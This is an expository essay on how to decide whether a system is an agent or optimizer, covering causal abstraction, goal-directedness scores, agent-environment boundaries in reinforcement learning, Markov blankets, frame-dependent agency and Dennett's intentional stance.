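### When a coarse model agrees with a finer one

Interventions can also show whether two descriptions agree. This is the idea behind causal abstraction, which Sutter and colleagues applied to neural networks. Rubenstein and colleagues gave an early definition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). Let τ translate fine states into coarse ones, and let ω translate interventions on the fine model into interventions on the coarse one. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the fine one if, for every allowed intervention i,

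P_coarse(ω(i)) = τ(P_fine(i)).

Here P_fine(i) is the probability distribution over fine states after intervention i, and P_coarse(ω(i)) is the distribution over coarse states after the corresponding intervention ω(i). Intervening and then coarse-graining must give the same result as coarse-graining and then intervening.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate this with an election. The fine model has 99 voters and two advertisements that a campaign can run. The coarse model replaces the voters with three groups of 33, each made up of voters who respond to the advertisements in the same way, and records each group's total vote. The two models give the same results when the campaign runs either advertisement. But if someone makes one voter vote yes, it isn't clear which intervention on the coarse model corresponds to this, because the group's total also depends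 on the other 32 voters.

They also show that the definition is too permissive. Two unrelated models count as exact transformations of each other if each has only one possible background condition and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing. The map τ just has to send every state of one model to the state that actually occurs in the other. Putnam's argument about the rock had the same flaw. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a similar failure, in which the coarse model still meets the definition although one of its causal links has disappeared.

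Beckers and Halpern respond with a series of stricter definitions. They first require the fine and coarse models to agree for every probability distribution over the background conditions. They then require τ to determine how interventions correspond, and every coarse state to represent some fine state. In a *strong abstraction*, every intervention on the coarse model must also have a counterpart in the fine one. In a *constructive abstraction*, each coarse variable must also summarise a separate cluster of fine variables, which resembles Chalmers's requirement of separate regions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) avoids part of the original problem in another way, by requiring interventions to match independently of the probabilities.

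The stricter definitions exclude some useful descriptions. Suppose a fine model records an object's mass, speed and height, and a coarse one records its kinetic and potential energy. An object with a mass of 1 kg, a speed of 1 metre per second and a height of 1 metre has a kinetic energy of 0.5 joules and a potential energy of 9.81 joules. Doubling only its mass doubles both energies. But fixing the mass alone still leaves every pair of energies possible, so under Beckers and Halpern's rule it corresponds to not intervening on the coarse model at all. The coarse model therefore predicts no change, and the energy description is not a strong abstraction. It becomes acceptable under a weaker definition if the modeller allows only interventions that set mass, speed and height together.

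So someone has to choose the allowed interventions, which Beckers and Halpern describe as those "that we care about for some reason or other". We could limit the choice to physically possible interventions, but the energy example excludes one of these. Consistency also doesn't single out a description. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* offers no criterion for choosing among exact transformations, and the plumber's description is consistent with the temperature description throughout the heater's basin. Causal abstraction can therefore remove misleading descriptions from D, but the remaining ones may still differ on whether there is an optimizer.

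### What a theorem about agents would have to show

To make the verdict invariant, someone would have to prove that agents survive the move from a fine model to a coarse one. Let M be a causal model with mechanism variables, τ(M) a coarser model of the same system, and G(M) the decisions, utilities and agents that the procedure finds in M. The theorem would have the form

G(τ(M)) = τ*(G(M)) for every τ in some class,

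where τ* is a fixed rule for translating the labels. Finding the agents and then coarse-graining would give the same result as coarse-graining and then finding the agents.

For this to work, τ would have to translate mechanisms as well as ordinary variables, and the matched interventions would have to include those that stop variables from depending on their causes. The rule τ* would have to predict when two agents become one, as in the actor-critic example. The definition of the class would also have to exclude the model that contains only the thermometer, without referring to agents.

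Kenton and colleagues come closest to such a result by listing conditions under which the procedure will find a given decision. The model must include either the decision's utility or a variable through which the decision influences that utility. The included variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour, and experimenters must be able to change its mechanism in a way the agent can respond to. A modeller who meets these conditions can drop other variables without hiding the decision. But anyone who uses the conditions to define D must already know which variable is the decision and which is its utility, which is the circularity described earlier.

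*Discovering Agents* contains no general theorem of this kind and leaves the removal of variables from models with agents to future work. It works through one example, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards. The paper drops the variables for the first round and merges the mechanisms of both rounds, and the procedure still identifies the choice as a decision and the reward as its utility. According to *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024), researchers have also used causal abstraction to relate problems of this type at several levels of detail, but such problems already assume that someone is choosing. It is unclear whether anyone has since proved a general theorem.

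### Causes at several levels of detail

One obstacle to such a theorem is that an ordinary causal graph can't properly represent fine and coarse variables together. Suppose a graph includes the energies of all the molecules in a room, their average, and a thermometer reading that depends on the average plus some noise. Once we know the average, learning the individual energies doesn't help us predict the reading, and once we know the individual energies, learning the average doesn't help either. If the graph represented both of these independences, the standard rule for inferring independence from a graph would imply that the reading is independent of the energies and the average together, which is false.

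In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) replace the causal graph with a list of independent sources of randomness, called *factors*. Every possible state of the world is a combination of one value from each factor, and every variable, fine or coarse, is a function of that state. A variable's *history* is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common, and one variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. They prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. A version of this theorem covers variables that are independent given a third.

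These models still take the factors as given. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed and the variable "same" records whether they match. If the factors are the two coins, the coins are structurally independent, and the first coin comes before "same". But the first coin and "same" are also statistically independent, and together they determine the second coin, so they could equally serve as the factors. The first coin then comes before the second. Both models have the same four outcomes with the same probabilities, but the causal order differs.

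Data can sometimes rule out a choice of factors. If the second coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the first coin and "same" are no longer independent, so they can't both be factors. But Garrabrant and colleagues note that every distribution has a trivial model with a single factor, so data can't rule that model out. In it, all variables that can vary have the same history, so none comes before another.

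Factored space models thus replace the problem of choosing variables with that of choosing factors. This makes it easier to compare levels of detail, because adding a coarse variable no longer changes the causal structure. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that the theory will help explain agents, but they don't use it to identify any. The essay about Mr Jones suggests a possible connection, in which a mechanism variable is a coarser description of the same behaviour that the ordinary variable describes in detail. If that could be made precise, modellers might not have to label mechanisms by hand.

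### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues avoid mechanism variables altogether. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. They start with a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. For each average utility the system could achieve, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. This produces a family of predictions, from pure chance to perfect pursuit of the goal. For a single choice among n actions,

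MEG = max E[log π(action | observations) − log(1/n)],

where π ranges over the family and E is the average over what the system actually does.

Suppose a mouse can smell whether cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction in the family also gives this a probability of 80 per cent, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual choice is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

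Adding a constant to the utility function or multiplying it by any nonzero number doesn't change the score. This includes negative numbers, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. The score is 0 for any outcome that the system can't influence.

MEG requires the modeller to choose which variables are actions and which are targets, and how finely to divide them. Suppose a mouse always takes the one path out of eight that leads to cheese. The score is log 2 (0.69) if the modeller records only "right path" or "wrong path", and log 8 (2.08) if the modeller records which of the eight paths the mouse takes. As with the ball in the valley, the result depends on a measure, here the assumption that a system without a goal would choose each recorded action equally often.

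The choice of target matters just as much. MacDermott and colleagues tested simulated agents in a grid where the goal region covered between one and four squares along each of two edges. As the region grew from one square to four, the score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more kinds of behaviour would have succeeded. When a program searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted their behaviour better than the one the researchers had given them.

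There is a theorem that relates scores for different targets. If a system can influence a later outcome only through some intermediate one, then

MEG(later outcome) ≤ MEG(intermediate outcome).

If a system's actions affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, the system must show at least as much goal-directedness towards tomorrow's outcome as towards next week's. This inequality holds across descriptions, which is a stronger result than *Discovering Agents* proves for its own labels. But because a system's actions come before all their effects, the inequality also means that the system scores at least as high towards its actions as towards any of those effects. Every deterministic system trivially gets the maximum score when the target is its own action, so the modeller has to exclude actions from the targets.

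*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that choices like these prevent any objective measurement of goal-directedness. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. MEG also models one agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. The main alternative is to look inside the system, as Xu and Rivera did when they trained classifiers to detect goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this approach depends on its training examples and still can't distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it.

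Their examples show that a single score can't identify the goal, but there may still be a fact of the matter about what the goal is. An experimenter could swap the cheese for another piece, or feed the mouse first, and see whether it still runs. Some pairs of goals will predict the same behaviour in every possible experiment, and the objection stands for those.

MacDermott and colleagues claim only that MEG measures how much evidence a set of variables provides for goal-directedness. A low score may mean only that the variables leave out the right target. MEG therefore fits the strict criterion poorly, because under that criterion one uninformative set of variables would disqualify the mouse. It fits the existential test better, provided the modeller excludes the system's own actions and fixes the list of possible actions before looking at the scores.

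## A reinforcement learner and the boundary with its environment

To calculate MEG, a modeller has to say which variables are the agent's actions and which belong to its surroundings. Researchers in reinforcement learning, who train programs to choose actions that earn reward, make the same division. They call the program the agent and everything else the environment. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) showed that standard theory can give different results depending on where researchers draw this boundary, then rebuilt part of the theory so that its results don't depend on that choice.

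### Shrinking the picture

A program that learns to play a video game receives each screen as a grid of pixels. Programmers commonly shrink this picture before passing it to a neural network, which predicts how much reward each button will lead to. The shrinking step can count as part of the game, in which case the agent receives small pictures, or as part of the agent, in which case it receives full-size ones. The same code runs either way, so the program learns and plays identically.

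The *optimal value function*, Q\*, does change. Q\*(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then plays as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose a missile takes up one pixel of the full screen and vanishes when the picture shrinks. The full-size screens with and without the missile have different optimal values, but shrinking turns them into one state with one value. Many guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that the network can represent Q\*, and this may be true for one boundary and false for the other.

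### Two contexts and one prediction

In a minimal example from Jiang, the learner meets context A or context B with equal probability in each round. The reward is 1 in A and 0 in B. There is only one action, and the learner's only available function predicts 0.5 in both contexts. Since this learner can't tell A from B, we can equally well describe the problem as a single context with a random reward of 1 or 0.

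The standard guarantee for the learner's average reward v is

v ≥ v\* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx)).

Here v\* is the best possible average reward, which is 0.5 under both descriptions. C depends on how thoroughly the training data cover the actions, and with one action it is 1. ε is the extra error from choosing a worse function than the best one available. It is 0 because only one function is available. The last term, ε_approx, is the average squared difference between the learner's best function and Q\*.

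| | Contexts apart | Contexts merged |
|---|---|---|
| Q\* | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| ε_approx | ½(0.5 − 1)² + ½(0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 |
| Guaranteed reward | 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 | 0.5 − 2√0 = 0.5 |

A guarantee of −0.5 is uninformative, because the reward in every round is at least 0. The learner's actual average reward is 0.5 under both descriptions, since it cannot choose wrongly.

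The prediction of 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25 against the actual payments under both descriptions, but the source of the error differs. When the contexts are kept separate, all of it counts as a fault in the learner's function, which should have predicted 1 in one context and 0 in the other. When the contexts are merged, all of it counts as chance variation in the payments.

### Conditions that ignore the boundary

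Jiang replaces the requirement that the learner can represent Q\* with a weaker one. Among the learner's functions there must be some f\* that meets two conditions:

- Its average prediction equals the average reward, for every distribution of situations that the learner's own functions could lead to.
- For every function f available to the learner, L(f) − L(f\*) equals the average of (f − f\*)² over the training data, where L is the average squared error in predicting rewards.

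The new guarantee is

v ≥ v(f\*) − 2√(Cε),

where v(f\*) is the average reward from acting on f\*. C now limits how much more two of the learner's functions can differ in the situations it may reach than they do in the training data.

In the example, f\* is the constant prediction 0.5. It meets the first condition because the average reward is also 0.5. It meets the second because the only function to compare it with is itself, which makes both sides 0. Acting on it earns 0.5, and ε is still 0, so the guarantee is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. This calculation is the same whether there are two contexts or one.

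The second condition is needed because a function that is right on average can still have a higher training error than one that is wrong on average. Suppose both contexts give a reward of 0.5. One function predicts 1 in A and 0 in B, and another predicts 0.6 in both. The first is right on average, but its squared error is 0.25 and the second's is 0.01, so the learner selects the second. The condition rules out the first function as f\*, because the second's squared error minus the first's is −0.24, while the average squared difference between the two functions is 0.26.

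Jiang generalises this into a sufficient condition for an analysis to be boundary-invariant. The assumptions and the definition of the optimal value may refer to states and actions only through the outputs of the learner's own functions, averaged over naturally generated data. There are three ways to break this rule by accident:

- Someone might bring in a function from outside the learner's set. A function that is 1 in A and 0 in B would separate the contexts again.
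- Someone might average over an artificial distribution that contains only context A, which has the same effect.
- Someone might keep the usual v\* as the standard of success, although it depends on the boundary too. Suppose the left button pays 1 in A and the right button pays 1 in B. The best average reward is 1 for a player who can tell A from B and 0.5 for one who can't.

Jiang admits that the condition is "not perfectly rigorous", because a strict version would be long-winded or too restrictive. It is still much more precise than an appeal to "natural" descriptions, and it doesn't refer to which systems are optimizers.

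### How the boundary changes what counts as optimal play

Another of Jiang's examples bears more directly on what a system is aiming for. In this game, the player's early moves determine a probability p, between 0.5 and 1, of winning a prize at the end. We can redescribe the final draw as a hidden state in which the left button wins with probability p and the right button wins otherwise. A player who can't see the hidden state should use the early moves to make p as large as possible, then press left.

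An expert who can see the hidden state always presses the winning button, so the early moves don't matter and the expert can make them at random. Copying those moves doesn't help a learner. An observer who assumed that the expert had the learner's view of the game might wrongly conclude that the expert didn't care about winning.

The most extreme boundary puts every future random event into the environment's starting state. On a computer, this roughly means copying the whole memory, including the random-number generator. The environment is then deterministic, and its optimal policy requires knowing how every random event will turn out, so no real player is optimal by that standard. But the average reward of a fixed policy is the same for every boundary, since anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the results.

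### What invariance costs

The classical theory relies on the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the value of the next:

Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)].

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The equation holds for every state and action separately. In Jiang's version, the two sides only have to agree on average over the distributions of states that the learner could naturally reach.

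This is enough to prove a guarantee for Fitted Q-Iteration, a standard algorithm that repeatedly improves its predictions using its own earlier ones. But we have to give up the classical value functions. The theory still has a function f\*, but its value in a single state no longer has a definite meaning, so we can't use it to say how good a particular position in a game is. Jiang doesn't recommend always giving up the classical value functions, partly because boundary-dependent proofs are easier.

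In return, the invariant assumptions become testable in principle. Suppose there are so many contexts that the learner never meets the same one twice. Each context's reward might be 1 or 0 at random on each visit, or it might be fixed. No algorithm can reliably distinguish these cases from a limited sample, yet the classical assumption that the learner can represent Q\* may be true in one and false in the other. Someone who could return to the same context could find out, but the result would depend on whether "the same context" includes the state of the random-number generator. The invariant assumptions involve only averages, which can be estimated from ordinary data, although checking them for every function and distribution would take a lot of computation.

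The invariance also depends on the learner's set of functions, which Jiang holds fixed. If we add a function that predicts 1 in A and 0 in B, merging the contexts is no longer a harmless redescription, because the function would need two values in the merged context. The admissible class therefore contains only boundaries that leave the outputs of the learner's functions unchanged. This is a principled way to choose D once someone has identified the learner, but it doesn't help us find the learner in an unfamiliar system.

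### The tree and the liver

Flint's approach applies to the whole system, so it doesn't require anyone to identify the learner. Some systems do divide fairly clearly into an optimizing part and a part that it changes, and *The ground of optimization* gives the example of a robot that moves a vase.

A tree doesn't divide like this. Natural selection explains how the seed came to exist, but it isn't part of the plot of land where the tree grows. The tree's DNA looks like a better candidate for the optimizer, since it stays the same while the tree grows. But altering the DNA in a few cells would hardly affect the tree, and DNA can't do anything without the rest of the cell and the water and energy that the whole tree collects. Flint concludes that the tree optimizes, but no part of it is "doing" the optimization to another part.

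Daniel Filan raised a puzzle for Yudkowsky's definition by asking whether the liver of a person working to make money is an optimizer with that aim, since the person would fail without it. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of it. Asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether the fuel pump is what really moves a car.

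This is a sensible response to the liver example, but it removes only the boundary between an optimizer and its surroundings. Someone still has to decide where the whole system ends. Flint, for example, puts the tree in a sealed cube with 100-metre sides. In the heated room example, moving this outer boundary changed the target.

### Looking for the boundary in the dynamics

Perhaps the way a system's parts influence each other already determines the boundary, so nobody has to choose it. The best-known such proposal uses *Markov blankets*. The Markov blanket of a variable is the smallest set of other variables whose values, once known, make everything else in the model irrelevant to predicting it.

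*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a burglar alarm. A neighbour, John, phones when he hears the alarm, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent. Once we know whether the alarm rang and how bad John's tinnitus is, learning that there was a burglar doesn't help us predict whether he will phone. The alarm and the tinnitus are the blanket of his call. In a causal graph, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

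The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others treat such blankets as the boundaries of living things. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) write that a blanket defines a system's boundaries "in a statistical sense". *Multiscale integration* goes further and describes blankets as a principled account of what does and doesn't constitute a system. It gives the example of a cell, where the membrane is the blanket because the inside and the outside affect each other only through it.

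Bruineberg and colleagues object that a blanket belongs to a model, and that treating it as a boundary in the world takes further argument. They examine Friston's influential 2013 simulation, in which particles in a "primordial soup" seem to form a cell with a membrane. The analysis records which particles affect each other electrochemically, labels the eight most densely connected ones as internal, and works out their blanket. The number eight was a choice, and a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would change the result. It is also unclear why the analysis leaves out the other forces in the simulation. The blanket surrounds the internal particles in space, but this is unsurprising when the particles are crowded together and affect only their near neighbours.

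Their second example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can each activate neurons in the patient's spine. Both are direct causes of the same effect, so the hammer is part of the command's blanket. If blankets were the boundaries of agents, the doctor's hammer would be part of the patient's boundary. We could avoid this by adding the stretched tendon to the model, between the hammer and the neurons. The tendon would then replace the hammer in the blanket, but only because we had chosen a more detailed model.

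The same circularity arises here, because we need the right model to find the right boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that once someone has justified the model, it isn't clear what the blanket adds. They also reject counting only blankets around systems that minimise *free energy*, a quantity that, in Friston's theory, living things keep low, because even the Watt governor on a steam engine can qualify as such a system.

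Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that blankets fall on a continuum between modelling tools and real boundaries. That seems right for the cell, whose membrane matters in many models. It doesn't help with the hammer, which enters or leaves the blanket when we add one variable.

### Too many boundaries

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, support using Markov blankets but accept that there are far too many, since every microscopic element has one at every moment. Their algorithm chooses among them by searching for the division into object, boundary and environment that gives the simplest account of how the whole system moves. The boundary can move, so the algorithm can follow a flame along a fuse.

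They tested it on Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in from one end knocks a ball out at the other. The algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. Its second most common solution labelled the still balls as the boundary, the ball swinging on one side as the object, and the ball swinging on the other as the environment. Both labellings are reasonable. On the fuse, the algorithm sometimes labelled the burned part as the object, but this solution scored worse than one that picked out the flame.

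Beck and Ramstead say that their labels are useful for prediction and needn't have any metaphysical significance. Their method is a good candidate for finding objects without assuming any goals. But a swinging ball is an object too, so finding an object's boundary doesn't show that the object is an agent.

Blankets can also be nested. *Active Inference*, a paper on social organisation, describes cells within trees, trees within patches of forest, and patches within grassland. *The fetus/infant*, on the attachment between mothers and babies, adds that organs have blankets and that each level can be seen as an agent, which would make the liver an agent after all. In *From cognitivism to autopoiesis*, Micah Allen and Friston call the limits of a blanket "essentially relative and variable".

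Even an agreed boundary doesn't show which side the agent is on. If the inside is independent of the outside given the Markov blanket, the outside is also independent of the inside. Reinforcement learning has the same symmetry. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that, under its general definitions, swapping actions with observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

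Experiments can break this symmetry if we already know which signals are the actions. In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) have a simulated robot act at random and check which of its readings change as a result. This separates what the robot affects from what only varies along with its behaviour. In 11 of 12 tests, a learner using only the selected readings did as well as one given the correct list. But the method starts from the robot's action signals, so it needs part of the boundary in advance.

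### Can an invariant verdict name an agent?

A verdict about which part of a system is the agent can stay the same wherever we draw the boundary, because the boundary we use to describe the system doesn't have to be the boundary of the agent. Astronomers can measure positions from the Earth or from the Sun and still agree about where the Sun's surface is.

A reader's review of *The ground of optimization* suggests what such a verdict might depend on. According to the review, an agent can steer any of a whole class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. We could test part of a system for something similar by moving that part and checking whether the target moves with it. If we move the robot to another room, it will put that room's vase in the corresponding place. If a surgeon transplants part of the money-maker's liver into a keen gardener, the gardener goes on gardening.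 The target moves with the robot but not with the liver, however we describe the two systems.

This test gives a better answer about the liver than Flint's refusal to answer, but it doesn't draw a sharp boundary around the agent. The robot's memory chip also carries the target if we put it into a similar robot, and so does the robot together with its charger. A willow grows from almost any cutting, so nearly every branch would pass. The network that plays video games would pass with or without the step that shrinks its input pictures, though without it the new surroundings would have to supply pictures that are already small.

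The smaller the part we move, the more its new surroundings have to resemble the old ones. We could therefore define the agent as the smallest part that keeps the same target when moved into most surroundings. But "most" requires a measure over possible surroundings, just as the size of the ball's target required a measure over positions.

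## A thermostat and the case that agency is relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and fifteen colleagues, nearly all at Google DeepMind, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without choosing a reference frame, which is a set of four commitments. The system's boundary is only one of the four, so people who agree where a thermostat ends and the room begins may still disagree about whether the thermostat is an agent.

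### Four commitments

Abel and colleagues start from a 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, under which an agent has to be separate from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust what it does in pursuit of that goal. What counts as meeting each condition depends on the frame.

The boundary could enclose the thermostat's control unit alone, or the heater as well. Jiang's result about game-playing programs is evidence that this choice matters. Niels Bohr similarly pointed out that whether a stick counts as part of the person holding it can depend on the activity.

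The source of an action is sometimes clear. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its own fall. A thermostat is between these cases, since cold air closes its switch but the switch turns on the heater. Kenton and colleagues found that whether the action starts with the thermostat depends on which variables the causal model includes.

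A frame also needs a principle that separates meaningful goals from meaningless ones. Keeping the room at 20 °C sounds like a meaningful goal, but without such a principle, one could equally say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

The last commitment is a standard for what counts as adaptation. If any change in output counts, the thermostat adapts, because it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. If its rule has to change, it doesn't adapt, because it responds to 19 °C the same way every time. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so it is more useful to ask what a system adapts to.

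### Goals that fit any behaviour

Much of the argument depends on the third commitment. Suppose a broken thermostat sends out the setting "20 °C" whatever the temperature is. One can still describe it as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20 °C, and it never fails.

There is an even more accommodating goal. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* try to work out what reward a system is pursuing from what it does. Suppose the reward is 0 for every action in every situation. Then the total reward is

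0 + γ·0 + γ²·0 + … = 0

for every possible way of behaving, so every way of behaving is optimal. The zero reward function is consistent with a working thermostat, a broken one, and one that tosses a coin. Watching a system in more surroundings can rule out other rewards, but never this one.

The obvious reply is that we can't predict anything from a goal that is consistent with every behavior. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) makes this reply precise by calling a system a *non-trivial agent* only if it acts rationally for some utility function and would also respond differently to the same inputs after some change in how the rest of the world works. The broken thermostat fails this test, and so does the working one taken alone, because rewiring the heater does not change the thermostat's switching rule.

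Banning constant rewards doesn't remove the difficulty, though. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) describe a system purely by how its outputs depend on its inputs. They then imagine an environment for it and a success event that it tries to bring about at least once. They prove that a behaviour is uniquely optimal for some choice of environment and success event exactly when it is deterministic.

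In the construction, somebody tosses a coin every minute until the thermostat first departs from its usual rule, and success means getting at least one head. A thermostat that follows the rule forever succeeds with probability 1, while one that departs from it after three tosses succeeds with probability 7/8. Following the rule exactly is therefore the only optimal behaviour, provided every temperature reading remains possible. If a reading were impossible, the thermostat's response to it wouldn't matter.

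A thermostat that switches at random can't be uniquely optimal in this way. Its chance of success is an average over the deterministic rules it mixes, and at least one of those rules does as well as the average. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), who give the proofs in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, comment that optimal systems therefore have no special detectable feature besides being deterministic. This makes it hard to recognise agents by asking whether some goal fits. But the coin-tossing goal predicts the thermostat's behaviour only because someone has copied the thermostat's rule into it.

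### What follows from disagreement

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is always relative to a frame, but their supporting claims are narrower. On the source of action, they claim only that "there exist cases" in which two plausible choices of variables disagree. Their claim about adaptation covers "many" systems, and their claims about boundaries and goals cover "nearly all". Two plausible frames that disagree about one thermostat don't show that all plausible frames disagree about every system.

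Even if each of the four conditions depends on the frame, a particular system's agency may not. An agent must meet all four, so a system that fails one of them in every frame is never an agent, even if the verdicts on the others vary. The broken thermostat seems to be an example. People can argue about whether it has a goal, but its output never changes, so there are no changes to count as adaptation under any standard. Abel and colleagues might answer with their earlier result that any policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on the standard. But they define adaptivity as the influence of inputs on outputs, and any standard by which a constant output counted as adaptive would be measuring something else.

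Their main claim is easier to defend if it means only that every measurement presupposes a frame. Measurements made in different frames could still all agree. To measure the ratio of a desk's length to its width, someone has to choose a unit, but the ratio is the same in inches and centimetres.

Agency can be relative to a frame without the choice of frame being arbitrary. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but harmless to people in ordinary amounts. A vet has a good reason to use the standard for dogs, and under that standard there is a correct answer about how much chocolate is dangerous. Abel and colleagues call the commitments in a frame arbitrary, but they also propose to compare principles for selecting frames. If one of those principles proved defensible, the choice would no longer be arbitrary.

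The paper acknowledges that it has no mathematical definition of a frame and no formal proof that agency depends on one, and that it is unclear which rules for choosing frames are defensible. Its argument therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a frame-free verdict on agency, but it doesn't show that such verdicts are impossible.

### When all admissible frames agree

One could accept that every verdict needs a frame and still hold that some verdicts are determinate. On this view, a system is an agent if it counts as one in every admissible frame and is not an agent if it counts as one in none. Otherwise, there is no fact of the matter. Philosophers often treat vague words this way. A man with no hair is bald by any reasonable standard, while a man with thinning hair is bald by some standards and not by others.

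This is more lenient than the strict criterion, under which a single negative verdict disqualifies a system. Suppose the first three commitments are fixed and met, and there are two admissible standards of adaptation.

| System | Does its output depend on its input? | Does its rule change with experience? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken thermostat | No | No | Not an agent |
| Working thermostat | Yes | No | Indeterminate |
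| Resident who learns when to turn on the heating | Yes | Yes | Agent |

These are sensible answers, and some comparisons hold under both standards even when the verdict differs between them. For example, under either standard, if the working thermostat is an agent, so is the resident.

But these answers depend on admitting exactly these two standards. If only the first is admissible, the working thermostat is definitely an agent. If someone adds a third, which counts only changes that a system passes on to its descendants, the resident becomes indeterminate too. Adding frames can make a definite verdict indeterminate, but never the reverse. The proposal specifies what to do when frames give different verdicts, but not which frames are admissible.

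Causal abstraction can settle part of that question. Jørgensen and colleagues return to the actor-critic program, which counts as two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser model. They show that the coarser model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one, so both counts can be correct. They also prove that non-trivial agency can't emerge at a higher level of abstraction, so an agent that appears only after detail is removed is a sign of a bad abstraction. The result doesn't help when a coarse model leaves out an agent, as happened to the thermometer's designer.

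### Prediction as the rule

Abel and colleagues mention one candidate rule, which is to choose the frame that predicts best. It comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. The *physical stance* is to use its composition and the laws of physics. The *design stance* is to assume that it will work as intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. The *intentional stance* is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

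Dennett applies the intentional stance very widely. In his description, a thermostat turns off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. An electrician explained to him how to protect a water pump by describing lightning as something that wants to take the best route to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking another.

Whether the stance works is still an empirical matter. Astrology is also a strategy for predicting people, and anyone it worked on would be an "astrological system", but as far as anyone knows there are none. Dennett therefore regards belief as objective, even though people can discern it only by using the stance and confirm it only by the stance's success.

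*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* sets out a well-known objection. A lectern isn't a believer, because we can predict its behaviour at least as well from physics as from its supposed wishes. But a Martian with unlimited scientific ability could predict people from physics too, so people would be believers relative to one another but not relative to the Martian.

Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's reply that the Martian would be missing "something perfectly objective". He imagined a prediction contest, which Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2* also quotes. A human observer sees someone get out of a car and fetch a bottle from a shop, and predicts at once that this person will get back in the car. The Martian has to chart every physical path, so the human's success looks like magic to the Martian. The pattern holds despite countless small physical differences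 in how the person moves.

This reply is convincing about the pattern but less so about its usefulness. The Martian could calculate that nearly all the paths lead back to the car, so the pattern is there for both observers, but only the human needs it. If we admit frames because they are useful, we have to specify to whom, which is unnecessary if we admit them because they capture a pattern.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) moved towards the second rule. According to *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, he grounds patterns in the compressibility of data. A log that records whether the heater is on or off each minute for one day has 1,440 entries. Anyone who has the temperature readings can replace the log with one line: on below 19.5, off above 20.5, otherwise no change. So the log contains a real pattern. But "do whatever keeps the room near 20" compresses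 the log about as well, so compression alone doesn't settle whether to describe the thermostat by its rule or by its goal. Dennett accepts that if two interpretations did equally well, no deeper fact would determine which was right.

### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. A *device* description states how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. An *agent* description states a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Let M_agent be the probability that agent descriptions, averaged according to their prior weights, give to the observed behaviour, and let M_device be the same for device descriptions. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

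P(agent) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

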